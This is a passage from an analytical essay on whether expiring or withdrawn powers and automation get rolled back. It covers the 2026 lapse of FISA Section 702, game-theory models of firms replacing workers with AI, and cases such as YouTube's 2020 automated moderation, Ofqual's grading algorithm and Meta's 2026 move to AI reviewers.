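Republicans lost control of Congress in the November elections, but the old Congress sat until January. In those weeks, Clayton, the attorney general and the CIA director wrote to congressional leaders asking them to renew the law. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) attributed the timing to the likelihood that a Democratic Congress would set stricter terms. Himes, who was due to become chairman of his committee, agreed with the officials. "Let's just take the win that's on the table," he said (Macon, 2026, *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*).

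The best chance of renewing the law was to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said there was no time to debate surveillance separately. If the renewal were added to the final text, members who wanted a warrant requirement could oppose the renewal only by voting against the whole bill. Congress had passed the short extension of December 2023 the same way.

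On 12 November a coalition of 27 groups asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of it. The organizers' announcement, *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026), argued that Democrats and privacy-minded Republicans would have more leverage in the next Congress. Waiting carried little immediate risk because the court's approval ran until March. John Cornyn, a Republican senator, and Adam Klein, a former official, replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that officials might then have too little time to get new orders before the old ones expired. Goitein answered that a new application automatically extends the existing certifications until the court rules on it.

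At the start of December, Congress had still not renewed the law. Negotiators had not published the final defence bill, and Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill. Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, doubted that a renewal could pass before the end of the year. The House planned to sit until 17 December and the Senate until 18 December.

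### Did the sunset clause work?

The surveillance began before any statute allowed it, continued through the gap of 2008, and continued again after June 2026. This could suggest that the clause failed, and that an expiry date changes the legal paperwork but not the practice.

The agencies are continuing the surveillance under a permission that the court granted while the law was in force, as a clause Congress wrote for this situation allows. The clause creates a grace period of up to a year, depending on when the court last gave its approval, and about nine months remained in June 2026. Without a grace period, a dispute over one appointment would have cut off a large intelligence programme overnight, and Congress would probably have given in and renewed the law unchanged. But a long grace period makes the deadline much weaker. Anyone who set an end date for a task delegated to AI would also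 have to choose how long a grace period to allow, because a firm cannot rehire and train a department overnight.

The grace period made it easier for both sides to hold out. Supporters of the programme could no longer threaten members with a sudden loss of intelligence, so reformers could safely vote no. Supporters could also wait, and Trump could tie the renewal to his election bill with little harm to his own agencies.

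The stronger evidence that the sunset clause worked is the number of votes needed to end the power. If Section 702 had been permanent, its opponents would have faced the retrieval problem and needed enough votes to overcome a veto. In June, a majority in the House alone was enough to block renewal. The clause also reverses the effect of a veto. Trump's vetoes in 2019 kept the border emergency in force, but if he vetoed a renewal with a warrant requirement, he would leave his own agencies without the law they are asking for. The clause removes most of the formal entrenchment that protects emergencies a president can renew alone.

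Reformers have used this leverage before. The 2008 law gave the court a larger role than the temporary law it replaced, and later renewals restricted the FBI's searches. The House bill of April 2026 included new safeguards after the House had rejected an unchanged extension. Himes himself predicted that a renewal by the next Congress would be "very different" from one passed in December, which is a good reason to think that the expiry gave reformers something to bargain with. By early December, however, the lapse had produced no new legal protections. If Congress adds an unchanged renewal to the defence bill, the lapse will only have interrupted the law for about six months.

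An expiry date also gives leverage to anyone who can block a bill, whatever they want in return. In 2026 that included a party objecting to an appointment and a president who wanted an election law. An older objection to sunset clauses is that they make powers easier to grant. A legislator who would refuse a permanent power may accept one for 180 days, and the central idea of the 2007 law, collection without a court order for each target, was still in use nineteen years later. The clause may therefore have helped the programme become law and then made it easier to challenge. The history of Section 702 does not show which effect was larger, since nobody knows whether the Congress of 2007 would have refused a permanent version.

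A renewal debate also does little good if members cannot find out how officials used the power. In its March 2026 approval, the court objected to search filters that let analysts read Americans' messages without the required records and approvals, according to a WIRED report cited in *Banner and Backbone*. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the administration missed a statutory deadline in September for declassifying the opinion.

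The surveillance is due to end on 17 March 2027, when the court's approval expires, but it may continue. After that date, according to the Congressional Research Service, officials will generally need an individual order for each target, based on probable cause, as under the rules of 1978. That would be an unusually complete retreat for a power that began in an emergency, and it is hardly practicable for 350,000 targets. If Goitein is right that an application keeps the old certifications in force, the government could gain some time by filing one before the date, though it is doubtful that the court could approve new certifications under a repealed law. The president might also try to act without Congress. On 6 June the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order authorizing surveillance to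 fill the gap. The programme would then rest on the president's authority alone, as it did in 2001.

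## Why one firm alone may lose by giving up AI

No law keeps a firm from giving up AI, and the obstacle people mention most often is that doing so would give competitors an advantage. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this idea in *The AI Layoff Trap*. They ask why firms would keep replacing workers with AI when every firm can see that laid-off workers buy less. Their answer is that each firm keeps everything it saves by automating, while its rivals bear most of the lost spending.

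### The automation game

A sector has N identical firms, each with L tasks. A person does a task for a wage w and AI does it for a lower cost c, so each automated task saves s = w − c. Firm i chooses what share of its tasks to automate, α_i, from 0 to 1, and starts with the easiest. Each further task is harder to hand over, so the cost of integration rises with the square of the share, with k setting how fast.

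Workers spend a fraction λ of their pay on the sector's products. A worker who loses a job makes up only a fraction η of the lost wage, through a new job or benefits. Each automated task therefore removes ℓ = λ(1 − η)w from the sector's sales. The firms sell the same amount at the same price, so they split the sales equally and each bears 1/N of any loss, whichever firm caused it. The profit of firm i is

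π_i = Π₀ + L × [s·α_i − ℓ·ᾱ − (k/2)·α_i²]

where Π₀ is its profit if nobody automates and ᾱ is the average share across the sector.

All the firms choose at the same moment, and only once. One more automated task brings a firm s, and costs it ℓ/N in sales and k·α_i in integration. It stops automating where the gain and the costs balance:

equilibrium rate = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms instead picked a common rate to make their total profit as large as possible, they would count the whole of the lost sales:

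cooperative rate = (s − ℓ)/k

Both rates stay between 0 and 1. When neither is at 0 or 1, the gap between them is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. The gap is zero for a monopolist, which bears the whole loss, and widens as competitors enter.

A firm earns less when its rivals automate, but its own best automation rate stays the same whatever they do. Economists call such a rate a dominant strategy, and it is why Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't expect promises of restraint to hold. If integration costs nothing and s is smaller than ℓ, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With enough competitors, every firm automates everything, although all of them would earn more if none did.

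### What a lone cut costs

This example is original, but its prices and spending shares come from an illustration in the paper. The wage is 1, AI costs 0.3, workers spend half their pay in the sector, and a laid-off worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost wage. That makes s = 0.7 and ℓ = 0.35. With ten firms and k = 1, each firm automates 0.665 of its tasks, though 0.35 would be best for the ten together. The table gives profit per original worker, compared with no automation.

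| What the ten firms do | Firm that differs | Each other firm |
|---|---|---|
| All automate 0.665 | – | +0.012 |
| All automate 0.35 | – | +0.061 |
| One cuts to 0.35, nine stay at 0.665 | −0.038 | +0.023 |
| One goes up to 0.665, nine stay at 0.35 | +0.111 | +0.050 |

If one firm cuts back on AI alone, its profit falls from +0.012 to −0.038. Total AI use still falls by exactly the amount the firm gave up, because its nine rivals have no reason to automate more in response. Together, the rivals gain about 0.099, roughly twice what the firm lost, because its rehired workers spend money with all ten firms.

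The loss of 0.05 is 5 per cent of the firm's original payroll. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) cites census figures from 2022 in which payroll was about 38 per cent of receipts in American professional services. For a firm like that, cutting automation alone would cost about 2 per cent of receipts, which is painful but probably not ruinous. The loss also grows with the square of the cut. Reducing automation by a tenth of all tasks costs 0.5 per cent of payroll, while giving up AI altogether costs 22 per cent, or more than 8 per cent of receipts. The claim that no firm will withdraw alone is therefore much stronger for giving up AI altogether than for making a small cut.

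Firms that cut back on AI together can do better than one that cuts back alone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the best automation rate for M firms acting together is (s − Mℓ/N)/k. If half of the ten firms join, each member automates 0.525 and earns +0.021, up from +0.012, even though the other five don't cut back. However, those five earn +0.036 without giving up anything, and any member could raise its own profit by 0.010 by quietly going back to 0.665. Such cheating is hard to punish because firms can't easily see how much their rivals have automated.

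### When the AI makes mistakes

Now suppose that AI works badly at only one of the ten firms, where each automated task costs 0.5 in refunds, corrections and lost goodwill. The firm's saving per task drops from 0.7 to 0.2, and its best automation rate drops from 0.665 to 0.2 − 0.035 = 0.165. Cutting back to that rate raises its profit by 0.125 per original worker, even if no rival follows, though it still earns less than before the errors appeared. If errors cost more than about 0.33 per automated task, the firm does better even by dropping AI completely than by staying at 0.665.

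Each firm's dominant strategy in this game is to automate until one more task would lose it money. That point shifts when the firm's own costs change. Competition discourages a firm from withdrawing AI that works well for it but does damage elsewhere, though not from withdrawing AI that fails it.

If all ten firms had the same errors, all ten would cut automation back to 0.165. That would still be too much. Each automated task would save 0.2 but destroy 0.35 in sales, so together the firms would do best with no automation.

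Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the share of the resulting lost sales that falls on other firms. In the example, a tax of 0.315 lowers every firm's automation rate from 0.665 to the cooperative rate of 0.35. Errors that cost a firm 0.315 per task would have the same effect on its choice. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would leave the rate at 0.665, because neither changes whether automating one more task is profitable.

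### Past choices do not bind

The game has a single round, so firms have no past automation to reverse. If a firm's costs change, it picks a new automation rate, as though it could refill its old jobs overnight and for free. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call automation "substantially irreversible" and use this to explain why agreements between firms would fail, but none of the model's equations include that irreversibility.

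The game therefore cannot produce a ratchet. Suppose sick cover and distancing rules during a pandemic add 0.2 to the cost of having a person do each task. The equilibrium automation rate rises from 0.665 to 0.865, then returns immediately to 0.665 when the pandemic ends. Competition explains why firms automate as much as they do, but not why they would still automate more after a temporary shock has ended.

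Integration costs can make automation hard to reverse. At a rate of 0.665, each firm has spent 0.22 per original worker on integration. The figures above assume that a firm recovers this money when it cuts back, which is right if the money goes on supervision, checking and maintenance. If the firm instead spent it on a one-off project to rebuild its software and departments, it recovers none of it. Cutting to 0.35 alone then costs the firm 0.21, four times as much as when it recovers the money. The firm with bad AI would not cut back, since each automated task still earns it 0.165 after errors. It would withdraw only if errors cost more than 0.665 per task. Real integration spending is a mixture of the two kinds, and a firm will tolerate more failure when the one-off part is larger.

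Hiring people back also costs money. If one round of the game lasts a year and integration is again a running cost, the firm with bad AI gains 0.125 a year per original worker by refilling half of its original jobs, or 0.25 per refilled job. If recruiting and training cost half a year's pay for each job, the rollback pays for itself in two years. A manager who expects the supplier to fix the software within a year could reasonably wait, even if the firm had no competitors.

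### When others decide whether a team pays

In the layoff game, a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do, but in Banerjee and Wang's version it does. Their firms sell local services, such as legal work, design or customer support. Each firm either keeps a full team that works with AI or replaces a share d of the team with AI. A firm rents AI by usage, so it pays little when it has few customers, but it has to pay a team all the time. But a full team earns more from each extra customer, because people can tailor the work, check it and answer for it.

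Let W be the payroll of a full team, M the size of the local market, and κ the extra profit that a full team earns per unit of that market. A firm gains by keeping its team when κM is greater than dW. M depends on the wages that all the firms pay, since employees spend part of their income locally. If most firms keep their teams, M is large enough that each firm gains by keeping its own. If most firms automate, M shrinks until each firm does better by automating too.

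In the central illustration, the market is 2.61 times payroll when every firm keeps its team, κ is 0.15, and each dollar of local wages adds 61 cents to the market. If AI can replace 37.5 per cent of a team, these figures imply that a firm surrounded by full teams earns more by keeping its own than by automating, by about 1.7 per cent of payroll. If every other firm has automated, a firm that rebuilds its team alone loses about 1.8 per cent of payroll every year, before counting the cost of rebuilding. The tipping point is where about 52 per cent of firms keep full teams.

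Firms in this model can reorganise only from time to time, and they pay a switching cost whether they automate or rebuild a team. A firm has to live with its choice until its next chance to reorganise, so it must guess what the others will do in the meantime. Banerjee and Wang prove that, over a range of starting points, two opposite guesses can both turn out to be correct for the same firms with the same technology. If firms expect others to automate, they expect a smaller market, so they automate and the market shrinks. If they expect others to rebuild, they rebuild too, and the customers come back.

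The cost of rebuilding teams makes a recovery much harder to sustain, according to a rough calculation that assumes a firm can reorganise every two years on average and discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. If rebuilding were free, a recovery could sustain itself as long as about 8 per cent of firms still had full teams. If rebuilding costs a tenth of annual payroll, or about three months' pay for each refilled job, at least 36 per cent of firms must still have them. Waiting makes a rollback harder even if AI does not improve.

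Unlike in the layoff game, a crisis here can have lasting effects. If a shock pushes enough firms to automate, the smaller market can keep them automated after the shock has passed. A subsidy that gets enough firms to rebuild can reverse this and can end once the market has grown, although Banerjee and Wang note that the government should continue it for longer if firms are pessimistic. In the layoff game, by contrast, the tax has to stay for as long as laid-off workers fail to recover their incomes.

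However, the range in which this can happen is narrow. With the central figures, both outcomes are possible only if AI can replace between 35.9 and 39.2 per cent of a team. Below that range, firms go back to full teams of their own accord, and above it, they automate even if every other firm has kept a team. Banerjee and Wang's more cautious assumptions shrink the range to less than one percentage point, and their boldest widen it to about eight. It shrinks further if wages fall when firms lay people off, because a cheaper team is easier to rebuild. Banerjee and Wang present these numbers as an illustration, not an estimate. If AI improves quickly, a sector could soon pass through the range, and pessimism would then no longer be the reason firms don't rebuild their teams.

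### When a task goes back to a person

In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) leave competitors out of most of their analysis. (This is Bonny Banerjee, not Soumen Banerjee, who co-wrote the Reverse Big Push.) They ask when an organisation that minimises its costs would move a task from a person to AI. Their rule compares the full cost of each, including the cost of what might go wrong. For AI, this includes errors, legal trouble and damage to reputation, which each organisation weighs according to its line of work. A hospital, for example, would give legal trouble a lot of weight.

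Banerjee and Singh call one of their results "Irreversibility of Automation", which overstates it. The result is that once AI is cheaper than a person, risks included, the task never goes back to that person, provided that AI does not become more expensive or riskier, people's costs and skills stay the same, the rules stay the same, and switching costs nothing. This is close to saying that a firm keeps choosing the cheaper option while it stays cheaper. The useful part is the list of changes that could bring work back, which includes people getting better at the job, AI becoming riskier, and new rules. Banerjee and Singh also list switching costs, which is odd because these normally keep a task where it is.

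In their model, a firm switches a task between AI and a person all at once. If a person costs 1 and AI costs 0.3, the firm keeps using AI when its extra risks are worth 0.6, but returns the whole task to a person when they are worth 0.75. The response is more gradual in the layoff game because each further task is harder to automate than the one before. A large firm would probably change gradually in either case, since its tasks would switch at different times, unless an event raised the risk of every task at once. Banerjee and Singh cite experiments in which people lost confidence in a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it still beat human forecasters. One public failure could therefore make a firm withdraw AI from work that the AI was doing well.

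### Identical firms and equal quality

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that all firms are alike. This assumption matters a great deal, because in the example with errors, a single firm with worse results has a good reason to retreat on its own. A firm's size also matters. A firm with 40 per cent of the market would bear roughly 40 per cent of the loss in demand it caused, and in the example it would automate 56 per cent of its tasks instead of 66.5 per cent. The incentive to hold back is weakest in fragmented industries, where a firm is also least able to reach an agreement with its competitors.

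The basic game also assumes that AI and people produce the same amount per task. In an extension, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let AI produce more, so a firm that automates more than its rivals takes market share from them. All the firms then automate more, and their gains in market share cancel out. If AI produces 20 per cent more per task than a person, and demand from outside the sector equals the sector's original payroll, the equilibrium rate in the ten-firm example rises from 0.665 to about 0.85. They don't consider AI that produces less, but the same formula applies, and AI that produces 10 per cent less lowers the rate to about 0.54. A firm that bought AI expecting it to match its staff, but found that it produced 10 per cent less, would take work back to protect its own sales.

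Once AI affects market share, rivals also undo a small part of a lone firm's rollback. When one firm cuts back, market share becomes more valuable to the others, and they automate a little more. With AI that produces 20 per cent more, this offsets only about 6 per cent of the firm's cut. The offset is small because the firm still serves its customers, with people doing the work. If it stopped offering the service, or had to raise its prices a lot, customers would go to rivals, whose machines would do the work. A stock exchange that slowed its trading while others stayed fast could lose business in the same way. The model mostly leaves out this effect, because every firm sells at the same price and no customer needs to leave.

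Governments face a similar problem. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that if only one country taxed automation, the tax could push it abroad. They suggest a border charge, like those some governments use for carbon, or an agreement between countries.

### Where the lost wages go

Readers are most likely to doubt the assumption that laid-off workers were the firms' own customers. Call-centre staff, for example, spend very little of their pay on what their employer sells. If workers spent 5 per cent of their pay in the sector instead of 50, the equilibrium rate would be about 0.70 and the cooperative rate 0.665, and the trap would almost disappear. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer that many sectors are automating at once and that workers in one buy from the others, so a single-sector model understates the damage. That is plausible, but the damage would then be a problem for the whole economy,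 and no single industry could solve it by agreeing to hold back.

Owners also spend some of their profits, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If laid-off workers moved into better-paid jobs, the effect would reverse and competing firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, because workers displaced in the past suffered large, lasting losses of income.

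Research on the wider economy offers some support for the layoff game and the Reverse Big Push. In Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, a Bank of Canada paper, AI lowers the demand for labour in the short run whether it replaces workers or makes them more productive, and it can cause unemployment when wages cannot easily fall. But the paper is mainly about how a central bank should respond. Neither of the other two models includes a central bank, which could cut interest rates and replace some of the missing demand.

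This changes little for a single firm considering withdrawal. Even if workers spend only 5 per cent of their pay in the sector, a firm that makes the same cut alone still loses 0.05, nearly all of it from the savings it gives up. Lost demand determines whether firms would be better off if they all held back. Someone who rejects the claim that firms lose customers still has to explain why a firm would give up AI that saves it money.

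Critics have mostly disputed the facts that motivate the model. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas open with recent layoffs that executives blamed on AI, including those at the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its staff in February 2026. The blog post *Our AI Fears Have Been Confirmed*, from Planet Earth and Beyond, cites the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, which found that companies "don't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale" and suggested that some use AI as an excuse for poor results. A blog is a weak source, and the objection doesn't affect the model's logic. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also concede most of it. They would look for falling profits in an industry with mass layoffs, and they say that AI has not yet displaced enough workers to produce that pattern. According to NDTV's *AI Layoff Trap*, Tsoukalas has warned readers not to take the paper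 as a prophecy of collapse or an argument against AI.

Banerjee and Wang pose the more substantial challenge. They treat the layoff game as the special case in which local wages matter too little to change any firm's best choice. If the layoff game is right, firms that agree to hold back will cheat, and only a lasting tax will stop them. If Banerjee and Wang are right, and the technology is in the narrow range where both outcomes are possible, a temporary push could be enough.

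If a firm blamed AI for job cuts it made for other reasons, it does not take anything back from AI by hiring people again.

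## Machines brought in during the 2020 pandemic: YouTube's moderation and England's exam grades

In the layoff game, a pandemic that makes human work more expensive raises automation only while it lasts. In spring 2020, the pandemic led two real organisations to hand work to machines. YouTube let software delete videos that people would normally have checked first, and England's exam regulator used a statistical model to grade students who could not sit their exams. Both gave the work back to people, YouTube after about six months and the regulator four days after students got their results.

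### YouTube without its reviewers

Before the pandemic, software already detected most of the videos that YouTube removed. YouTube (2018) reported that it removed 7.8 million videos between July and September 2018, and that machines first detected 81 per cent of them. The software normally passed a suspicious video to a human reviewer, who decided whether it broke the rules. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter.

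In March 2020 YouTube sent many of its reviewers home. Low (2020), a blogger who reposted a *Financial Times* report, puts the whole team at 10,000. YouTube let its software remove videos without human review, which would take down some harmless ones, rather than rely on the remaining reviewers, which would leave some harmful ones up. It knowingly accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those categories more than tripled. To limit the harm to users, it mostly stopped issuing strikes (formal warnings that can cost a user their channel) for videos that no person had reviewed.

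| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 or 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | just over 41,000 | more than 160,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |

The appeal counts come from MyJoyOnline and the reinstatement counts from The Verge Today. For removals in the first quarter, TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives a lower number than Tubefilter (2020), a news site about online video. Only the lower number is consistent with YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled. But Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) reports that YouTube removed 8,988,500 videos in the same months of 2019, and the increase from that figure was only 27 per cent.

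Half of the appeals succeeded, but users appealed fewer than 3 per cent of removals, presumably those where they thought they had a good case, so the share of all removals that were wrong may have been lower. Appeals probably also missed most of the mistakes and left a lot of harmless videos deleted. They restored about 160,000 videos in spring 2020, whereas reviewers clear millions of flagged videos in a normal quarter. The difference does not measure wrongful removals, because the software may have left up many uncertain cases. Many owners had little reason to appeal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42 per cent of the removed videos had no views, and a removal without a strike did the owner little harm.

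In September Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing back more human reviewers. *YouTube's AI moderators flag far more videos than humans do*, an article in Input, quotes him explaining that machines were good at finding videos quickly, but people made more nuanced decisions about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment.

The errors probably did not cause the return to human reviewers on their own. YouTube had warned users in March to expect more removals, so it had expected the errors. In August, before Mohan's interview, it said it was already sending reviewers to the most important areas as they became able to work again. The company had treated the arrangement as a stopgap from the beginning, but the errors help explain why it didn't keep the arrangement once it had a choice.

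### Ofqual's grading model

On 18 March 2020 Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, cancelled that summer's exams in England, including A-levels, which students take at 18 and universities use to choose between applicants. Roger Taylor, who chaired the exam regulator Ofqual, later told MPs in his *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* that Ofqual had advised holding socially distanced exams. But Williamson told Ofqual to work out grades without exams, and to keep them from rising much above the previous year's.

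Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved, and to rank the students in each subject. The estimates were generous. In its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), Ofqual calculated that they would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the highest, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in one year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how their students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so using the estimates unchanged would have favoured students with optimistic teachers.

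Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' rankings but replaced most of their grades. For each school and subject, its model predicted the share of students who should get a given grade or higher:

P = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's students who reached that grade in the previous three years. The rest of the formula adjusts for a stronger or weaker year group. Ofqual used national data on how students with particular results at 16 usually do at A-level to predict the share reaching the grade among the school's past students (p) and among its current ones (q). If q is higher than p, the current students did better at 16, and the school's prediction goes up. The factor r is the proportion of students with usable results at 16, either in the past years or in 2020, whichever is lower, so the adjustment shrinks when some of those results are missing.

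In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7 per cent of a school's past students had got a B or better. The national pattern predicted 38.3 per cent for those students and 43.7 per cent for the 2020 group, a difference of 5.4 points. The model multiplied this difference by a weight of 0.89 and added it to the school's past result, which gave 47.5 per cent, or about 17 of the school's 35 students. The teachers' ranking of the students determined which 17. In a subject with enough students, the model did not use the grades that teachers had proposed.

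A student's grade therefore depended heavily on how earlier students at the same school had done. If nobody there had got an A* for three years, and the new group looked no stronger on average, the model predicted no A* grades, however good the best student was. Ofqual knew about this problem. Taylor told MPs that it affected about 0.2 per cent of grades, which would be roughly 1,400 at A-level, and that Ofqual could not know in advance which ones to change. It relied on appeals to correct them.

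Very small classes caused another problem, because a few past results are a poor guide to new ones. Where a school had few students in a subject, Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' estimates, which were generous. Private schools had many such classes. Their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Taylor said private schools would have had an even larger advantage if Ofqual had used teachers' estimates throughout.

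### The withdrawal

Students received their A-level results on 13 August. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reported that morning that the model had lowered 39.1 per cent of the 718,276 grades from the teacher's estimate, left 58.7 per cent unchanged and raised about 2 per cent. That meant about 281,000 grades were lowered, about 25,000 of them by two grades or more. Ofqual stressed that 96.4 per cent of final grades were within one grade of the estimate, but one grade can decide whether a student gets a university place.

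Taylor announced the withdrawal on 17 August in the *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020). Each student would get the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. The change also covered GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, whose results were due later that week. The next day, Williamson said in *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results* (2020) that the process had produced more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve.

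Taylor told MPs in September that the model had failed to win public confidence even where it worked as Ofqual intended. Students would not accept a lower grade based on a ranking and a statistical prediction when they had not had a chance to sit the exam. In the consultation, 89 per cent of respondents had supported the aims of the statistical adjustment, as had the teaching unions, but they had not yet seen how it would affect particular students. Taylor added that a better algorithm would not have helped, since Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had also introduced similar models and withdrawn them. This argument suits Ofqual because it makes the design of its own model matter less, but four withdrawals in one summer do suggest that the problem was not limited to that design.

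### Why both ended so quickly

The exam model hurt hundreds of thousands of students on the same morning. They were identifiable and often had a university place at stake, so newspapers and MPs easily found cases. YouTube's mistakes did less damage and happened one at a time, but the owner of a deleted video usually knew about it and could complain.

Complaints are a poor measure of accuracy, however, because students complain about grades that are too low and hardly ever about grades that are too high. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* examined the teachers' grades afterwards, and TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* (2021) reports that they were on average about half a grade higher than in earlier years. The model's grades were closer to those of earlier years than the teachers' grades that replaced them. The inflation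 also harmed people such as applicants from other years competing for the same opportunities, but they were harder to identify and had no results day to prompt a protest.

Both organisations also still had people who could do the work. Schools had sent in more than 5 million estimated grades and rankings by early June, so Ofqual could switch with almost no extra work and nobody had to assess a student again. The change disrupted universities much more, because they had already been offering places based on the first results. YouTube could recall people who had been doing the same job a few months earlier.

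Neither YouTube nor Ofqual lost anything to a rival by returning decisions to people. Ofqual regulates every exam board in England and imposed the same model on all of them, so students could not switch to a more automated board. YouTube does compete for viewers and video makers, but the makers had more reason to leave a site that deleted their work by mistake than one that paid for more reviewers. A rival without human reviewers would have saved money, but nothing suggests that the saving was large enough to matter to YouTube in 2020.

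Both cases met all of these conditions, so they cannot show which condition mattered most. A larger collection of withdrawn systems helps answer that question.

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. The team, from the Data Justice Lab research group, searched news and government documents and asked experts in each country. By September 2020 it had found 61. In 18 cases, mostly involving facial recognition, a ban or moratorium came before the system was in use. Three more systems never got past planning. Public bodies withdrew 31 others after putting them into use and dropped the remaining nine after a trial.

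Most cancellations had more than one cause, so the numbers below add up to more than 61.

| Factor in the cancellation | Systems |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical investigation by journalists | 24 |
| Legal action, including bans by city councils | 19 |
| Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
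| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Intervention by politicians | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| The company stopped offering the system | 3 |

The most common factor is the one the layoff game would predict, since users in that model give up AI that fails them. The table never lists losing ground to competitors as a factor, but welfare offices and police forces have no competitors. The collection is therefore good evidence that public bodies can withdraw automated systems, but weak evidence about firms. It also contains no systems that survived, and few governments publish a register of the systems they use, so nobody can say what proportion of government systems the 61 represent.

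The public bodies usually took much longer than Ofqual to cancel their systems. Redden and colleagues studied some of the cancellations closely and give the start and end years of twelve systems. The median time from start to end was about four years, though some of that time went on planning and trials.

Australia's robodebt system shows how long a harmful system can last even when no rival stands to gain. It sent thousands of people incorrect notices saying they had been overpaid benefits and had to repay the money. Some lost their homes. The errors were visible, the victims were identifiable, and officials had been able to check debts before the system existed. It still ran for nearly four years, despite government reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. Michigan used a similar system, which accused people of unemployment fraud, for two years despite its known problems.

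Two differences from the exam results probably explain most of this. Robodebt's victims received their letters separately, and many were poor or ill and had to prove their innocence, so campaigners had to connect the cases. The agency also lost little from its mistakes, at least until the courts became involved, because a wrong notice could still bring in money, whereas Ofqual's errors were damaging it within hours.

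The Michigan case also shows that law can protect a return to human decisions. In 2017 the state legislature required officials to detect fraud manually, so bringing the software back would need a new law. But legal obligations can also make a system harder to drop. After Indiana automated its welfare system and thousands of people lost food stamps or medical cover, the state was still bound by its contract with the supplier, and the two fought a long court battle. Firms and agencies that buy AI from outside may therefore be less free to drop it than those that build their own.

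### Meta and its reviewers in 2026

YouTube's video removals fell from their pandemic level. Google (2022) reported more than 5.6 million between July and September 2022, half the total of spring 2020 and fewer than in the same months of 2018. This fits a rollback that held for at least two years, but the evidence is indirect. Removals also depend on how much bad material people upload, and the total does not show how many videos a person had checked.

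Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, decided in 2026 to give AI more of its reviewers' work, although no emergency had prompted it. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported on 19 March that the company would soon rely less on outside contractors such as Accenture, whose staff review posts by hand. Meta had used simpler AI for years to detect spam and abuse, but the new systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to Social Media Today, Meta plans to introduce them over several years, and only after they have consistently done better than its current methods. People will still do some of the work, including account appeals and reports to the police, according to eMarketer's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*.

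By June the change seemed to be moving quickly. The OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists a news report whose headline claimed that AI was replacing half of Meta's human reviews. One headline is weak evidence for that figure, and it is unclear which reviews the figure covers.

Cost was clearly part of the reason. The same entry describes the aim as reducing costs and improving enforcement, and Social Media Today noted that the March announcement came days after reports that Meta planned to cut up to 20 per cent of its staff to become more efficient. But Meta also claims that the new systems are better. In early tests, according to TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*, they found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did and made over 60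 per cent fewer errors. These are Meta's own figures, for one kind of content, and the company has an obvious interest in them. If they hold up more widely, Meta's situation is the reverse of YouTube's in 2020, when the software was cheaper to run in a lockdown but worse at judging videos. Returning the work to people would make Meta's enforcement less accurate as well as more expensive.

Meta's decision is therefore weak evidence of a ratchet. Six years after the pandemic began, the obvious cause is that language models have become good and cheap enough, which would probably have happened without any lockdown. Running for months with fewer reviewers may have taught platforms how far they could cut human review, but the effect of that lesson on the removal figures can't be distinguished from the effect of better software. The 2020 rollback lasted as a response to the emergency, but it didn't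 permanently protect reviewers' jobs because it depended on reviewers being better than the machines.

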